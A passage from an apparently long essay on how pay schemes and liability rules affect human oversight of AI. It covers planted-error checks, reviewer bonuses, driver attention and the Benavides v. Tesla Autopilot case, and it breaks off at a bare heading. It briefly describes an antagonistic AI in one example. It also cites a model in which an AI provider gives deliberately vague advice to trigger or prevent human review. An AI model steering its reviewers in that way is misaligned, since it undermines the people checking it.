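An employer can sometimes do better by weakening the AI or by leaving the decision to the worker. Suppose the worker's favourite project is worth 2 to them instead of 1, and effort can't exceed 1. With an 80% AI in charge, the worker's effort is 0.4 and the employer gets 0.872. If the employer weakens the AI to 50%, effort rises to 1 and the employer gets 0.95. If the worker makes the decision instead, the employer gets 0.90.

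Suppose the 80% AI in the original example is antagonistic, and half of its suggestions are for a project worth 0.9 to the employer and nothing to the worker. Effort rises from 0.6 to 0.8 and the employer's payoff rises from 0.86 to 0.872, which is still less than the 0.90 the employer would get without any AI.

Other theorists have reached similar conclusions. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes work by Guan and colleagues showing that the AI that is most accurate alone may not give the best results when paired with a person. It also describes work by Lu and Tomlin showing that a forecasting tool may reduce managers' own forecasting effort. There is less evidence from people at work. Dell'Acqua's recruiters spent longer on each application when they had the less accurate of two imperfect AIs, but the improvement in their decisions was small and uncertain.

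Weakening the AI also lowers the quality of every decision the worker doesn't correct, and workers may use a better AI of their own. *Toward a Bad Job Economy* (Fahn, Li and Sun, 2026) cites a survey in which employees used personal AI tools at more than 90% of firms, though only about 40% had bought official subscriptions. An employer who wants both a good AI and an attentive worker has to consider pay, which the model of decision rights leaves out.

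### Paying for correct answers

Bonuses for accuracy stop working well when most of the accuracy comes from the AI. In 2025 Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School named this problem the human-AI contracting paradox. The more reliable the AI, the more an employer must pay to keep a person checking it. According to an article by the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, a rational employer may respond by delaying adoption of the AI, by relying on it entirely and accepting some failures, or by choosing a less reliable system that keeps people engaged.

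Yin, Su and Li (2026) model the problem in general terms in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*. An AI's answer is wrong with probability *p*. The worker can submit it unread or put in effort *e* to check it, catching an error with probability *q(e)*. The employer sees only whether the submitted answer is right.

In the simplest case, q(e) = e, the burden of effort is ½e², and the employer pays a reward R for each correct answer. Each unit of effort then raises the worker's expected pay by pR, so the worker chooses e = pR. To get an effort of 0.5, which catches half of the AI's errors, the employer needs a reward of 5 if the AI is wrong 10% of the time and 50 if it is wrong 1% of the time.

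| AI's error rate | Reward per correct answer | Average pay per task | Errors corrected per 1,000 tasks | Pay per corrected error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 4.75 | 50 | 95 |
| 1% | 50 | 49.75 | 5 | 9,950 |

The burden of the worker's effort is only 0.125 per task in both rows. Nearly all of the pay is for answers the AI got right anyway. With the better AI, a worker who submitted everything unread would earn 49.50 per task, only 0.25 less than one who caught half the errors.

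Yin and colleagues prove that if pay rises in proportion to the number of correct answers, the pay needed to sustain a given effort grows at least as fast as 1/p, where p is the AI's error rate. For any pay rule based on correct answers, including random spot checks, bonuses for reaching a target, and pay that depends on agreement with other workers, they find a lower limit on the required pay that grows with the logarithm of 1/p. This limit grows much more slowly, only doubling when errors fall from 10% to 1%, but it still increases without bound as p approaches zero.

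These theorems depend on the assumption that pay can't be negative, which rules out fines. If the employer could charge a worker 50 for each wrong answer and the AI's error rate were 1%, the worker would again choose an effort of 0.5. The worker would lose an average of 0.25 per task in fines and would accept the job for a flat 0.375 per task. But if the AI's error rate fell to 0.1%, the fine would have to rise to 500 to keep effort at 0.5, and few people could pay that.

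The proof of the broader theorem also requires a single pay rule to work at every error rate. An employer who knows the error rate can adapt the rule to it. At a 1% error rate, for example, the employer could pay about 82 for each run of 100 tasks that has no mistakes and nothing for other runs. The worker's best effort is again 0.5, and average pay falls from 49.75 per task to about 0.50. As the AI improves, the employer can keep pay per task roughly constant by lengthening the runs.

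Long runs also have drawbacks. The employer has to check whether every answer was right, which is the work the reviewer was supposed to do. Careful workers would still get nothing for about 39% of runs. And a worker who suspects that an early mistake has spoiled the run has no reason to keep trying.

The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative article recommends specialised AI, which is predictably good at some tasks and bad at others. This predictability can reduce the rewards an employer needs to pay. Suppose the AI errs on 1% of tasks, but all the errors fall in a recognisable tenth of the tasks, where it is wrong 10% of the time. The employer needs to pay a reward of 5 on that tenth and nothing extra on the rest, an average of about 0.48 per task instead of 49.75. Well-calibrated confidence ratings could also identify the tasks where errors are likely, as long as the AI isn't confidently wrong.

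### Planting mistakes and paying people to catch them

Yin and colleagues propose paying workers to check the AI's answers by planting mistakes for them to find. The employer turns a random share of tasks into sentinel tasks, where the AI's answer is deliberately wrong and the employer knows the right one. Workers earn a bonus for each sentinel task they get right. Since they can't tell which tasks are sentinels, they have a reason to check them all.

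In the simple case, effort equals the share of sentinel tasks multiplied by the bonus. With a share of 5% and a bonus of 10, effort is 0.5, the same as with the rewards of 5 and 50 above. The worker catches half of the sentinels, so the average bonus is 0.05 × 0.5 × 10 = 0.25 per task. This amount doesn't depend on how often the AI makes a mistake on its own. The employer must also prepare the sentinels and pay for the time people spend on them.

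Sentinels keep attention affordable, but it may still not be worth the bonuses. If the AI has a 1% error rate, 250 in bonuses over 1,000 tasks leads the worker to correct about five real errors. At a 0.1% error rate, the same bonuses per task lead the worker to correct only about one real error in every 2,000 tasks. An employer may therefore sensibly leave a very accurate AI unchecked, unless its remaining errors do great harm.

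Yin and colleagues tested their scheme only in simulations. To reach the same precision, it cost roughly 80% less than the alternatives with political survey data and 70% less with protein data. The simulated workers chose their effort using the theory's formula, so the simulations don't test how real people would respond. When the simulated workers responded only 25 to 75% as strongly as the employer expected, the scheme still gave more precise results than the alternatives.

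### Can workers spot the fakes?

A worker who recognised every sentinel task would work on those and ignore the rest. Yin and colleagues point out that partial suspicion does less damage. In the example above, where 5% of tasks are sentinels, a worker who thinks an ordinary task has a 4% chance of being one reduces their effort from 0.5 to 0.4. The safest sentinels are real AI mistakes that people later corrected, because they don't look artificial. Invented errors are easier to produce in quantity, but they can be too obvious, or so slight that a careful worker reasonably accepts the answer.

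For years, airports have used a system called threat image projection, which adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's belongings and then tells the screener whether they caught it. Under EU rules, screeners at many airports must retrain and pass a test before they return to work if their detection rate falls below a minimum. The incentive is therefore the threat of retraining rather than a bonus.

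In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger asked 51 screeners at a European airport to judge how realistic 600 of these images were. Screeners there had caught 88% of the planted threats. After correction for the mix of images in the sample, 34% looked unrealistic, either because the threat seemed wrongly placed or because no attacker would have put it there. One such image showed a gun lying on top of a small purse. The figure was 65% when the system put the threat among loose items in a tray, and 8% when it put the threat inside a bag.

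The researchers still consider the system useful, since two-thirds of the images look real and screeners who do well on it also do well on a separate certification test. They think the detection rate probably overstates how many real threats screeners would find. For instance, if screeners caught every unrealistic image, they caught about 82% of the realistic ones. So planted errors may rank workers fairly and still overstate how well all of them perform.

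Planted targets can also improve detection without any reward. People tend to miss targets that they seldom see, and *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) puts the share of real targets in baggage checks and cancer screening well below 1%. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students searched for a T among Ls, and only one display in ten contained a T. When the researchers mixed in 50 extra displays that all contained a T, and revealed this afterwards, the students found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays, with no increase in false alarms.

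Later experiments by Becker and colleagues narrowed this result. Some students looked for either a T or an O, and the benefit for each letter depended on how often it had appeared in the extra displays. Eye tracking showed that students looked more often at items resembling the letter they had seen most, but did not inspect more items overall. The benefit came less from the feedback than from making that letter seem more common.

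Errors planted to test reviewers therefore need to resemble the ones that matter. Reviewers may not recognise corrected mistakes from last year's AI as a test, but those mistakes could still direct their attention to errors that this year's AI no longer makes.

The size of the planted errors also affects how many of them reviewers catch. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI's ratings of teaching videos after researchers had changed some of the ratings. The experts caught 44% of the changed ratings overall, 29% of those off by two points and 55% of those off by four. An employer could make a review team look much better or worse by changing the size of the planted errors.

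The same experts also doubted 10% of the correct ratings. If the AI were wrong about one rating in a hundred, they would rightly doubt around four ratings in a thousand and wrongly doubt 99. In the sentinel model, a checker never doubts a right answer. Where checkers do, an employer who pays for more suspicion will also have some right answers changed to wrong ones, or will have to pay for the time it takes to confirm them.

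Tests can sustain effort even when workers know they are being tested. *The challenge of variable effort crowdsourcing and how visible gold can help* describes experiments in which online workers faced questions that openly tested them. Testing workers both at the start and regularly afterwards kept quality up better than doing only one, and warnings and bonuses based on quality helped further. The experiments used labelling tasks, so they don't show how well open testing works for people who review an AI.

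### Bonuses for deciding without the AI

An employer can also pay people for working out an answer themselves. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, start from the same trade-off as Dell’Acqua's model, in which people accept advice to save the effort of checking it. Suppose a right answer pays 6 pence and solving the problem takes effort that the worker values at 1 penny. A worker who would be right 90% of the time can expect 4.4 pence from solving it, after subtracting the effort. Accepting the answer of an AI that is right 75% of the time gives an expected 4.5 pence, so the worker accepts the AI's answer even though it is less reliable.

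A bonus for correct independent answers can remove this bias. It should equal the money value of the worker's effort divided by their chance of being right, which is 1.1 pence here. With that bonus, the worker accepts the AI's answer only when the AI is at least as likely to be right as they are.

To test the idea, the researchers gave 180 online participants five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted images. Each image came with an AI's answer and a rough confidence level. Participants could accept the answer or go to a second screen and choose one themselves. For each correct answer, a third of them earned 6 pence. Another third earned 3 pence, plus 3 more if they had chosen the answer themselves. The rest earned 3 pence, plus 6 more if they had chosen the answer themselves and the AI's confidence was low.

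| Pay | Accepted the AI's answer | Correct answers | Images completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 50.5% | 64.3% | 25.4 |
| Bonus on every image | 13.0% | 63.2% | 26.9 |
| Bonus when the AI is unsure | 19.9% | 65.3% | 23.6 |

Both bonuses sharply reduced how often people accepted the AI's answer. Some of this drop was only apparent, because participants with a bonus on every image more often chose to decide for themselves and then submitted the AI's answer. Some of these matches were honest agreement, but participants also wrote that when they agreed with the AI, they had "solved" the image to collect the money.

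Holstein and colleagues conclude that the targeted bonus improved decisions and the general bonus made them worse, but the evidence is weak. The targeted bonus raised accuracy by one percentage point, or 0.09 standard deviations. According to the published tests, chance is very unlikely to explain this gain, but the tests seem to treat the sample as much larger than it was. With 60 people in each group, a difference would ordinarily have to be about 0.36 standard deviations to be statistically significant at the usual threshold.

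The targeted bonus showed the most promise on images where people usually beat the AI. Accuracy on those images was 57.3% with the bonus and 49.9% without one, but even that gap could be due to chance in a sample of this size. The bonus also made the work feel more demanding, and people finished fewer images.

### When employers stop asking for careful work

If care becomes too expensive to pay for, an employer can redesign the job so that it no longer requires any. Fahn and colleagues study an employer who can't observe effort and can't pay less than nothing. A worker who tries hard always succeeds, and one who does the minimum succeeds with probability *q*. To make hard work worthwhile, the employer must pay at least

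(burden of high effort − burden of low effort) / (1 − q)

for each success. The three economists assume that AI makes both kinds of effort easier, but makes minimal effort easier by more. They base this on studies in which AI mainly helped people reach an acceptable standard. The gap between the two burdens therefore grows, and so does the pay needed to make hard work worthwhile.

For example, suppose a success is worth 10 to the employer and *q* is 0.6. Hard work is a burden of 4 and minimal effort a burden of 2, and the worker could get a net benefit of 0.5 elsewhere. The employer pays 5 for success and keeps 5, and the worker's net benefit is 1. AI then lowers the burden of hard work to 3.5 and that of minimal effort to 1. To keep the worker working hard, the employer would now have to pay 6.25 for success, which would leave only 3.75. The employer does better to accept minimal effort,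 pay a flat 1.5 and keep 4.5 on average.

Although the AI makes every kind of work easier, both sides end up worse off than before, with the worker getting 0.5 instead of 1 and the employer 4.5 instead of 5. The employer would rather ban the AI, but workers can often use it unnoticed. Fahn and colleagues describe this as a change from a "good job" to a "bad job". Workers lose discretion and responsibility for quality, though the task may stay the same. The researchers expect this mostly where workers have poor alternatives, because such workers will accept low pay for an undemanding job. They argue that governments could protect good jobs by improving those alternatives, for example through unemployment benefits.

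This differs from the contracting paradox, in which effort gains the worker less because the AI leaves few errors to correct. Here the worker's effort matters as much as before, but getting by with little effort has become easier. In both cases, the employer has to pay more for careful work. Colliard and Zhao (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Rents of Finance Workers*, describe a related effect in finance, where better AI makes an investment more likely to succeed even if the worker shirks, so firms have to pay workers more to keep them trying.

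Whether workers gain or lose then depends partly on whether the employer still needs careful work. If a success in the example were worth 20 instead of 10, the employer would keep the demanding job after the AI arrived and raise the pay for success from 5 to 6.25.

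## How liability rules change users' attention and manufacturers' choices

An employer can pay a reviewer to look for an AI's mistakes. Drivers and other private users are not paid to do this, but they may have to pay for the harm they cause. Liability rules divide the cost of that harm between the user and the manufacturer. In Obidzinski and Oytana's models, the user pays a share α and the manufacturer pays the rest.

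The division of liability between user and manufacturer affects how closely the user watches the AI, how much the manufacturer spends on improving it, and whether it reaches the market at a price people will pay. A rule that improves one of these can make another worse.

### How the user's share changes attention

In the earlier example of chosen attention, *h* is nine times *k*. Users who pay for only a share α of the harm consider only that share when they decide how closely to watch. The quantity *x*, which compares the stakes with the effort of paying attention, becomes α(1 − π)h/k. The table shows the result for an AI that handles 90% of situations.

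| User's share of the harm | Attention *m* | Expected harm | Attention cost | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.47 | 0.125k | 0.112k | 0.237k |
| Half | 0.31 | 0.214k | 0.048k | 0.262k |
| None | 0 | 0.450k | 0 | 0.450k |

Attention falls from 0.90 for someone acting alone to 0.47 for a user who still pays for all the harm, so only the further fall to 0.31 is moral hazard. That further fall raises expected harm by about 70% but total cost by only about 11%, because the user saves some effort. When users pay nothing, total cost is 0.45k, the same as for a person acting alone, so an AI that handles nine situations in ten brings no overall benefit, even before counting its development cost.

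Obidzinski and Oytana state that making users bear a larger share of the harm raises their attention by less as the AI becomes more autonomous. In the example, this is true only when attention is below one half. Raising the user's share from half to all of the harm raises attention by 0.13 at 50% autonomy, 0.16 at 90% and 0.04 at 99%. The gain peaks at about 84% autonomy. It is smaller at low autonomy because users are already careful and have little room to improve.

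All of this assumes that people choose their attention. In the version of the model where attention simply drops as autonomy rises, changing α doesn't affect attention. Obidzinski and Oytana's results are also theoretical, so they can't show how strongly real users respond. In the month-long Tesla study, drivers learned to avoid penalties that came within seconds of a lapse, whereas a claim for damages comes much later, if at all.

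### Why users who know their limits should pay

Obidzinski and Oytana prove that if all users are sophisticated, meaning that they foresee their own inattention, it is best for users to pay for all the harm. This result follows from how the AI is priced. They assume that the manufacturer is a monopolist and charges the most users will pay, which is the amount the AI saves them. In the example, a user acting alone has a total cost of 0.45k, so the price is 0.45k minus the user's own costs with the AI.

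| User's share of the harm | Price | Damages the manufacturer pays | Left for the manufacturer |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.213k | 0 | 0.213k |
| Half | 0.295k | 0.107k | 0.188k |
| None | 0.450k | 0.450k | 0 |

(The last column is before the cost of developing the AI.)

Users who expect to pay for harm will pay less for the AI, so harm reduces the manufacturer's income even when it doesn't pay damages. The manufacturer therefore already has a reason to improve the AI. Making it pay damages doesn't strengthen that reason, and it gives users less reason to watch the AI. In this example, the manufacturer would prefer users to be liable.

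Liability can give a manufacturer a reason to limit its system's autonomy, because more autonomy makes users less attentive and the manufacturer pays part of any resulting damages.

These results hold only if users can pay the damages they owe. A user whose savings cover only half of any damages will be as inattentive as one who is liable for half. If the manufacturer owes nothing, the victims bear the other half, and it doesn't affect the price. The economists Hay and Spier proposed in 2005 that the manufacturer should pay whatever the user can't. In the example, this would compensate the victims and give the manufacturer a reason to reduce the harm, but the user's attention would stay at 0.31.

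### Users who don't foresee their own inattention

Naive users think they will always respond correctly when they have to intervene. They value an AI for the effort it saves them and ignore the harm it might prevent or cause. A manufacturer can't charge them more for a product that leads to less harm, so it has too little reason to develop one unless it has to pay damages.

Obidzinski and Oytana illustrate this with the two AIs whose expected harm was 12 and 6. Each intervention takes effort that the user values at 40. The low-autonomy AI costs 5 per user to develop and makes 40% of interventions unnecessary, so a naive user will pay 16 for it. The high-autonomy AI costs 25 and makes 80% unnecessary, so a naive user will pay 32. A quarter of users are naive. The table shows the manufacturer's profit per potential user.

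| What the manufacturer sells | Users pay for the harm | Manufacturer pays for the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Low autonomy, to everyone | 11 | −1 |
| High autonomy, to everyone | 7 | 1 |
| High autonomy, to sophisticated users only | 2 | 2 |

The high-autonomy AI is better for society, with a total cost of 39 per person compared with 41 for the low-autonomy AI. When users pay for the harm, the manufacturer prefers the low-autonomy AI. When the manufacturer pays, it earns more from the high-autonomy AI, provided it sells to everyone.

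The manufacturer can earn even more by raising the price to 42. Sophisticated users will pay this because they know that they cause harm when they act alone and that the manufacturer will now pay for any harm they cause with the AI. Naive users won't pay it, so they act without the AI. Obidzinski and Oytana conclude that manufacturer liability improves the product but can shrink its market.

Liability lowers profit only when the manufacturer sells to both sophisticated and naive users. Sophisticated users will pay more for the AI when the manufacturer is liable for more of the harm, and the higher price exactly offsets the extra damages, but naive users will not pay more. If most users are naive, a liable manufacturer may not develop the AI.

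The example is actually less favourable to manufacturer liability than Obidzinski and Oytana suggest, because they omit an option. A liable manufacturer could sell the low-autonomy AI to sophisticated users only, who would pay 26. It would then earn 0.75 × (26 − 12) − 5 = 5.5, more than any other choice. So liability would leave the product no better and would shrink its market, and total cost would rise from 41 to 44.5. No other division of the harm would lead this manufacturer to sell the high-autonomy AI to everyone. (The profit of 11 is also too high. When users pay for the harm, sophisticated users will pay only 14 for the low-autonomy AI, since it raises their expected harm from 10 to 12. The profit is then 9, which is still the highest in that column.)

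If 60% of users were naive instead of 25%, manufacturer liability would work as intended. Selling only to sophisticated users would earn at most 0.6, so the manufacturer would sell the high-autonomy AI to everyone for a profit of 1. The case for manufacturer liability therefore depends on the share of users who misjudge their own attention, a share that Obidzinski and Oytana assume rather than measure.

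This result also depends on the manufacturer being a monopoly. Obidzinski and Oytana expect that competing manufacturers would sell sophisticated users an AI with the right level of autonomy and naive users a different one with too little.

In their model, the AI never causes harm by itself. Y. Chen studies AI products that can injure third parties directly and finds that manufacturers may choose too much autonomy. Making manufacturers pay more than the actual harm can leave society better off, even if it discourages research. For extreme risks, where no one could pay for the harm, Chen finds that regulation can work better than liability.

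### Users who overrate the AI

People who know their own limits can still misjudge a machine's. *Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules* (Obidzinski and Oytana, 2025) models a user who thinks an AI adviser is more accurate than it is. For example, a doctor receives a prediction about whether a patient is ill and can make an effort to find out whether treatment would help. If the doctor finds that it wouldn't, they don't treat the patient, which also prevents harm when the AI is wrong.

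The benefit the doctor sees in a little more effort is proportional to

α × (1 − perceived accuracy)

If an AI is right 95% of the time but a doctor believes it is right 99% of the time, the doctor counts only a fifth of the real benefit of checking its advice. If the burden of effort e is ½e², the doctor makes a fifth of the optimal effort. A doctor who is also liable for only half of the harm makes a tenth of the optimal effort.

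Users who overrate the AI also distort the manufacturer's choices, because they pay for the accuracy they perceive. If they perceive an improvement from 90% to 94% as one from 97% to 98%, they will pay for only a quarter of the gain, and the manufacturer will invest too little. If perceived accuracy rises faster than real accuracy, the manufacturer will invest too much. A monopolist has no reason to correct either mistake.

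Without this bias, Obidzinski and Oytana again find that users should pay for all the harm. With it, making the manufacturer pay a share can help, but only under certain conditions. Sharing liability directly reduces the user's effort, which is already too low. Effort can rise only if the liable manufacturer makes the AI less accurate and users respond by checking more. This is similar to an employer deliberately keeping an AI unreliable so that workers stay alert, which is an odd thing for a safety rule to encourage.

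The conditions depend on how fast perceived accuracy rises compared with real accuracy, which Obidzinski and Oytana acknowledge will vary between algorithms and settings. Not all users overrate AI. The radiologists in the CheXpert experiment gave the AI's predictions too little weight. Full liability leads users who underestimate the AI's accuracy to make too much effort.

Alternatively, a negligence rule would make the manufacturer pay only if its AI fell short of a minimum accuracy. Obidzinski and Oytana doubt that courts could set the minimum well, because manufacturers know more than regulators about which improvements are feasible. Courts would also struggle to find out how much a company had invested. And a minimum can't help where the bias leads the manufacturer to invest too much.

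### When buyers can't see how reliable the AI is

The argument for user liability relies on buyers noticing when a product gets better. In *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2026) consider what happens when buyers can't tell.

In their model, an expert such as a surgeon or lawyer can take a safe course worth 0 or a risky one worth V. In bad circumstances, the risky course causes harm H to someone else and damages the expert's reputation by *d*. The expert asks a generative AI for advice. The AI either gives a reliable answer, which is right, or hallucinates an answer that is right half the time. The expert can spend effort checking the advice, which catches some hallucinations.

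De Chiara and colleagues compare operator liability, where the expert pays for the harm, with developer liability, where the developer pays if the expert followed the AI's advice. They prove that operator liability gives the expert the right incentives for checking and for choosing a course of action, because the expert faces all the consequences. Developer liability distorts both choices.

The distortion can be large. In one of their graphs, V and *d* are 4, H is 20, circumstances are bad 30% of the time, and a check takes an effort of 0.2 and catches 80% of hallucinations. According to their formulas, a liable expert avoids the risky course if the AI is reliable less than about 14% of the time. Between 14% and 89%, the expert checks any advice to take the risky course, and above 89% follows it unchecked. An expert who isn't liable follows such advice unchecked however unreliable the AI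 is.

This seems to favour operator liability, but it leaves out the developer's choice of whether to improve the AI's reliability. Buyers know the reliability that existing technology provides but can't see any improvement on it. Under operator liability, the developer can't charge for an improvement and doesn't pay for the harm, so it makes none. Under developer liability, it invests in reliability to reduce the damages it will owe. The table applies the same formulas to two levels of existing reliability.

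| Existing reliability | Who is liable | Reliability after investment | Does the expert check? | Cases that end in harm | Combined gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Expert | 50% | Yes | 1.5% | 1.12 |
| 50% | Developer | 63% | No | 5.5% | 0.99 |
| 80% | Expert | 80% | Yes | 0.6% | 2.04 |
| 80% | Developer | 89% | No | 1.6% | 2.19 |

The combined gain is the value of the decisions minus harm, reputational damage, checking and investment. It is larger under operator liability when existing technology is poor, and larger under developer liability once reliability passes about 65%. De Chiara and colleagues conclude that the best rule may change as AI improves.

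At 80% reliability, however, the rule with the larger combined gain leads to harm nearly three times as often. Its gain is larger because the expert saves the effort of checking and no longer rejects hallucinated advice that happened to be right. Victims are no worse off if damages fully compensate them, but that is hard to believe for a death or a permanent injury. The ranking could change if H understates the loss.

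Under developer liability, some experts with a lot of reputation to lose check the AI's advice more than they should. Others, knowing they won't check once someone else is liable, avoid the AI and choose the safe course too often. De Chiara and colleagues also consider making the developer pay only if the expert checked the advice. This encourages checking, but some experts would check only to pass on the blame, and a court would need proof that the expert had checked.

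If buyers could see how much the developer had improved the AI, making users liable would lead to the best investment as well as the best decisions, because the price would rise with reliability. This already happens when sophisticated users buy an AI whose autonomy they can observe. Independent tests that buyers trusted would therefore strengthen the case for user liability. The need for a rule also depends on who is harmed. A company whose own data leaks through a faulty AI-written program already bears the loss, so it doesn't need the law to make it careful.

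Liability can also affect what advice an AI provider gives. *Algorithmic Advice, Human Review, and Shared Liability* (Yang, 2025) studies a provider that knows how confident its algorithm is in each case and decides how much of this to reveal to a person who can pay for a closer review. Both lose from mistakes. The provider may give vague advice to trigger or prevent a review, and the two together can do worse than the better of them would alone. Yang finds that moving liability towards the person reduces this problem.

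### Harm that involves other people

The economic models so far divide the harm between one user and one company, but an AI agent may rely on a model from one company, tools from another and an application built by a third. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies a standard principle from the economics of accidents. When several parties can each reduce a risk, any party that bears none of the loss will do too little to reduce it. In the book's example, a supervisor is liable for approving an agent's last step when the error came from the system that retrieved its information. The supervisor may not be able to see that error, and the retrieval system's designer has no reason to prevent it.

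Moral hazard can also arise among potential victims who never bought an AI. Di, Chen and Talley (2019), in *Liability Design for Autonomous Vehicles and Human-Driven Vehicles*, simulate roads shared by self-driving cars and human drivers. The manufacturer sets how careful its cars are through the quality of their sensors, and human drivers then choose their own level of care. In the simulation, once self-driving cars make up more than about a tenth of traffic, human drivers take less care around them as the cars become more careful. Human drivers are also less careful around self-driving cars than around each other.

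The formula for crashes makes this response likely. In the main simulation, the probability of a crash between a self-driving car and a human driver is

1 / (1 + 20 × car's care + 20 × driver's care)

If the driver and the car both have a care level of 0.2, raising the car's to 0.5 cuts the benefit of a little more care from the driver by almost two-thirds. The liability rule counteracts this by dividing the loss according to how careful each party was relative to a legal standard. If the standards are equal, a driver who is half as careful as the car pays two-thirds of the loss.

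In the main simulation, total crashes still fell as self-driving cars became more common, so the drivers' response cancelled only part of the safety gain. But when the manufacturer gave ten times as much weight to sensor costs, its cars were less careful than people, and crashes increased while self-driving cars made up 10% to 30% of traffic.

Di and colleagues look for the legal standard that minimises the total cost to society. When most cars are self-driving, this standard allows slightly more crashes than treating both sides equally would, but saves on care. The paper gives conflicting accounts of which side the best standard favours, so it offers little guidance on whether to be stricter with drivers or manufacturers. Its numbers are illustrative and do not come from observed traffic.

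### When there is no driver to watch

In a world of fully self-driving cars, liability can't make drivers more attentive because there are no drivers, but it can still affect how safe the cars are and how far people travel in them. In *On the Redesign of Accident Liability for the World of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), the legal economist Steven Shavell argues that ordinary liability would influence both poorly, and proposes that those responsible for accidents pay damages to the state instead of to the victims.

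If two self-driving cars collide and each owner loses $25,000, the accident costs society $50,000. If each owner has to compensate the other, each pays $25,000 and receives $25,000, so each is still $25,000 worse off, as they would be without liability. Both therefore count only half of the cost when they decide how much to pay for safety and how far to travel.

Making manufacturers liable still leaves each owner facing only $25,000 of the $50,000 loss. Shavell expects manufacturers to recover the damages through a fee for each mile travelled. The fee covers the $25,000 that each manufacturer pays, but owners are compensated for their own losses as passengers. If the damages go to the state instead, each owner pays $25,000, directly or through the fee, and also bears their own $25,000 loss, so each faces the full $50,000.

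Travelling further puts other people at more risk. In Shavell's example, two cars come close enough to collide 50 times a year. If one owner travels 10% further, this rises to 55, which also raises the other owner's risk. A negligence rule can lead manufacturers to build cars that are safe enough. The manufacturers then owe nothing, and passengers face only their own losses, so people travel too much.

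The economist William Vickrey similarly wrote of ordinary drivers in 1968 that each driver in an accident should bear the whole loss to everyone involved. The same reasoning applies to attention. In the example with 90% autonomy, two drivers who compensate each other for equal losses each count half of the harm, so their attention is 0.31. If they paid the state instead, their attention would be 0.47.

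Shavell's proposal would leave victims without damages, so they would have to rely on insurance or their own savings. The argument also fits collisions between cars better than other accidents. If a self-driving car hits a pedestrian and nobody else suffers a loss, ordinary manufacturer liability already makes the company pay for all the harm.

*Car accidents in the age of robots* (De Chiara, Elizalde and colleagues, 2021) models roads shared by self-driving and ordinary cars, with drivers and victims as separate people. It concludes that everyone should pay for the harm their cars cause, whether or not they were careful, because this makes a self-driving car worth more to buyers. Suppose a driver spends 3 on being careful and still causes an expected harm of 2. A car that takes over both burdens is worth 5 to this driver if drivers must pay for all harm, but only 3 if careful drivers owe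 nothing. If the self-driving car would cause a harm of 1, its manufacturer is left with 4 under the stricter rule and 3 under the other, before the cost of making the car careful. The difference equals the harm the car prevents, and it gives the manufacturer a reason to invest.

This result also assumes a monopoly, though De Chiara and colleagues argue that it would hold even if the manufacturer could charge buyers different prices. They add that the case for the stricter rule weakens if victims can also prevent accidents, since a negligence rule can encourage victims to be careful. Because passengers in self-driving cars would ignore the harm caused by extra travel, they recommend that passengers also pay the state after an accident. Unlike in Shavell's scheme, the manufacturer would still compensate the victim.

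## Liability law as it stands

When a court divides damages between a user and a manufacturer, it sets something like the economists' α, but after the accident and usually according to fault. A person who failed to watch an AI may also face criminal charges, while the manufacturer usually faces only a civil claim that its product was defective. The rules differ considerably between countries, and several will change over the next two years.

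### Level 2 crashes in the United States

In the United States, a person using a Level 2 system is legally the driver and must obey every traffic law while the car steers. Victims can also sue the manufacturer under state product-liability law. Before 2025, judges dismissed many such cases against Tesla, and the company settled others (Fortune, 2025). In the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, the driver had been drinking and the jury cleared Tesla (Marquette University Law School, *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*).

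*Benavides v. Tesla* was the first of these trials in which the victim was someone outside the Tesla. On the night of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot limited the car to 45 mph on that road, but he was pressing the accelerator and driving at 62 mph. He dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car ran a stop sign and hit a parked SUV, which struck the couple standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was badly injured.

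The fullest account of McGee's attention is in a June 2025 pre-trial ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions*. McGee acknowledged that if he had been watching, he would have had a clear view of the junction for at least 1,000 feet, about 11 seconds at his speed. He also testified that he had known it was his job to watch the road and stop at stop signs, but he had expected the car to stop for a parked vehicle. The car detected the stop sign, the SUV and a pedestrian but did not sound an alarm or brake. Tesla maintained that pressing the accelerator had overridden the automatic braking.

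In the three months McGee had owned the car, Autopilot had locked him out 23 times for inattention. The 14 drivers in the month-long Tesla study had 16 lockouts in total. He often pulled over, shifted into park and back into drive, and resumed using Autopilot. On the trip that ended in the crash, the system had already locked him out once, and one more chime would have locked him out again. Tesla recorded all this but did not significantly restrict his use of the system.

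Tesla argued that McGee was the only cause of the crash. The judge replied that under Florida law an injury can have several causes, and a defect can be one without being the main one. She ruled that a jury could reasonably find that Autopilot's design had made drivers complacent and that a safer design would probably have kept McGee more attentive. Tesla's liability therefore depended partly on how Autopilot affected the driver's attention.

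The plaintiffs argued that Tesla should have confined Autopilot to suitable roads, monitored drivers with a camera and made the car brake for hazards outside its lane. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla, objects that these features were not standard in 2019, the year whose standards Florida law applies to the car. Braking for more hazards would also have caused more false alarms, and a car that brakes unnecessarily may be hit from behind. The plaintiffs answered that Cadillac was already restricting its system to the roads it was designed for.

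The hardest question was whether McGee would have reached for his phone in an ordinary car. The plaintiffs' experts conceded that he might have. Studies of other drivers provide only limited evidence on this question. If automation exactly doubled distraction, half of the distracted moments would have happened anyway, so it would have to more than double distraction before it was more likely than not to have caused any one lapse. In the last two weeks of the Volvo study by Reagan and colleagues, drivers in the three groups were 1.1, 2.6 and 1.8 times as distracted with the automation as without it. McGee's own testimony about what he expected the car to do was probably better evidence than such studies.

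### The verdict and the appeal

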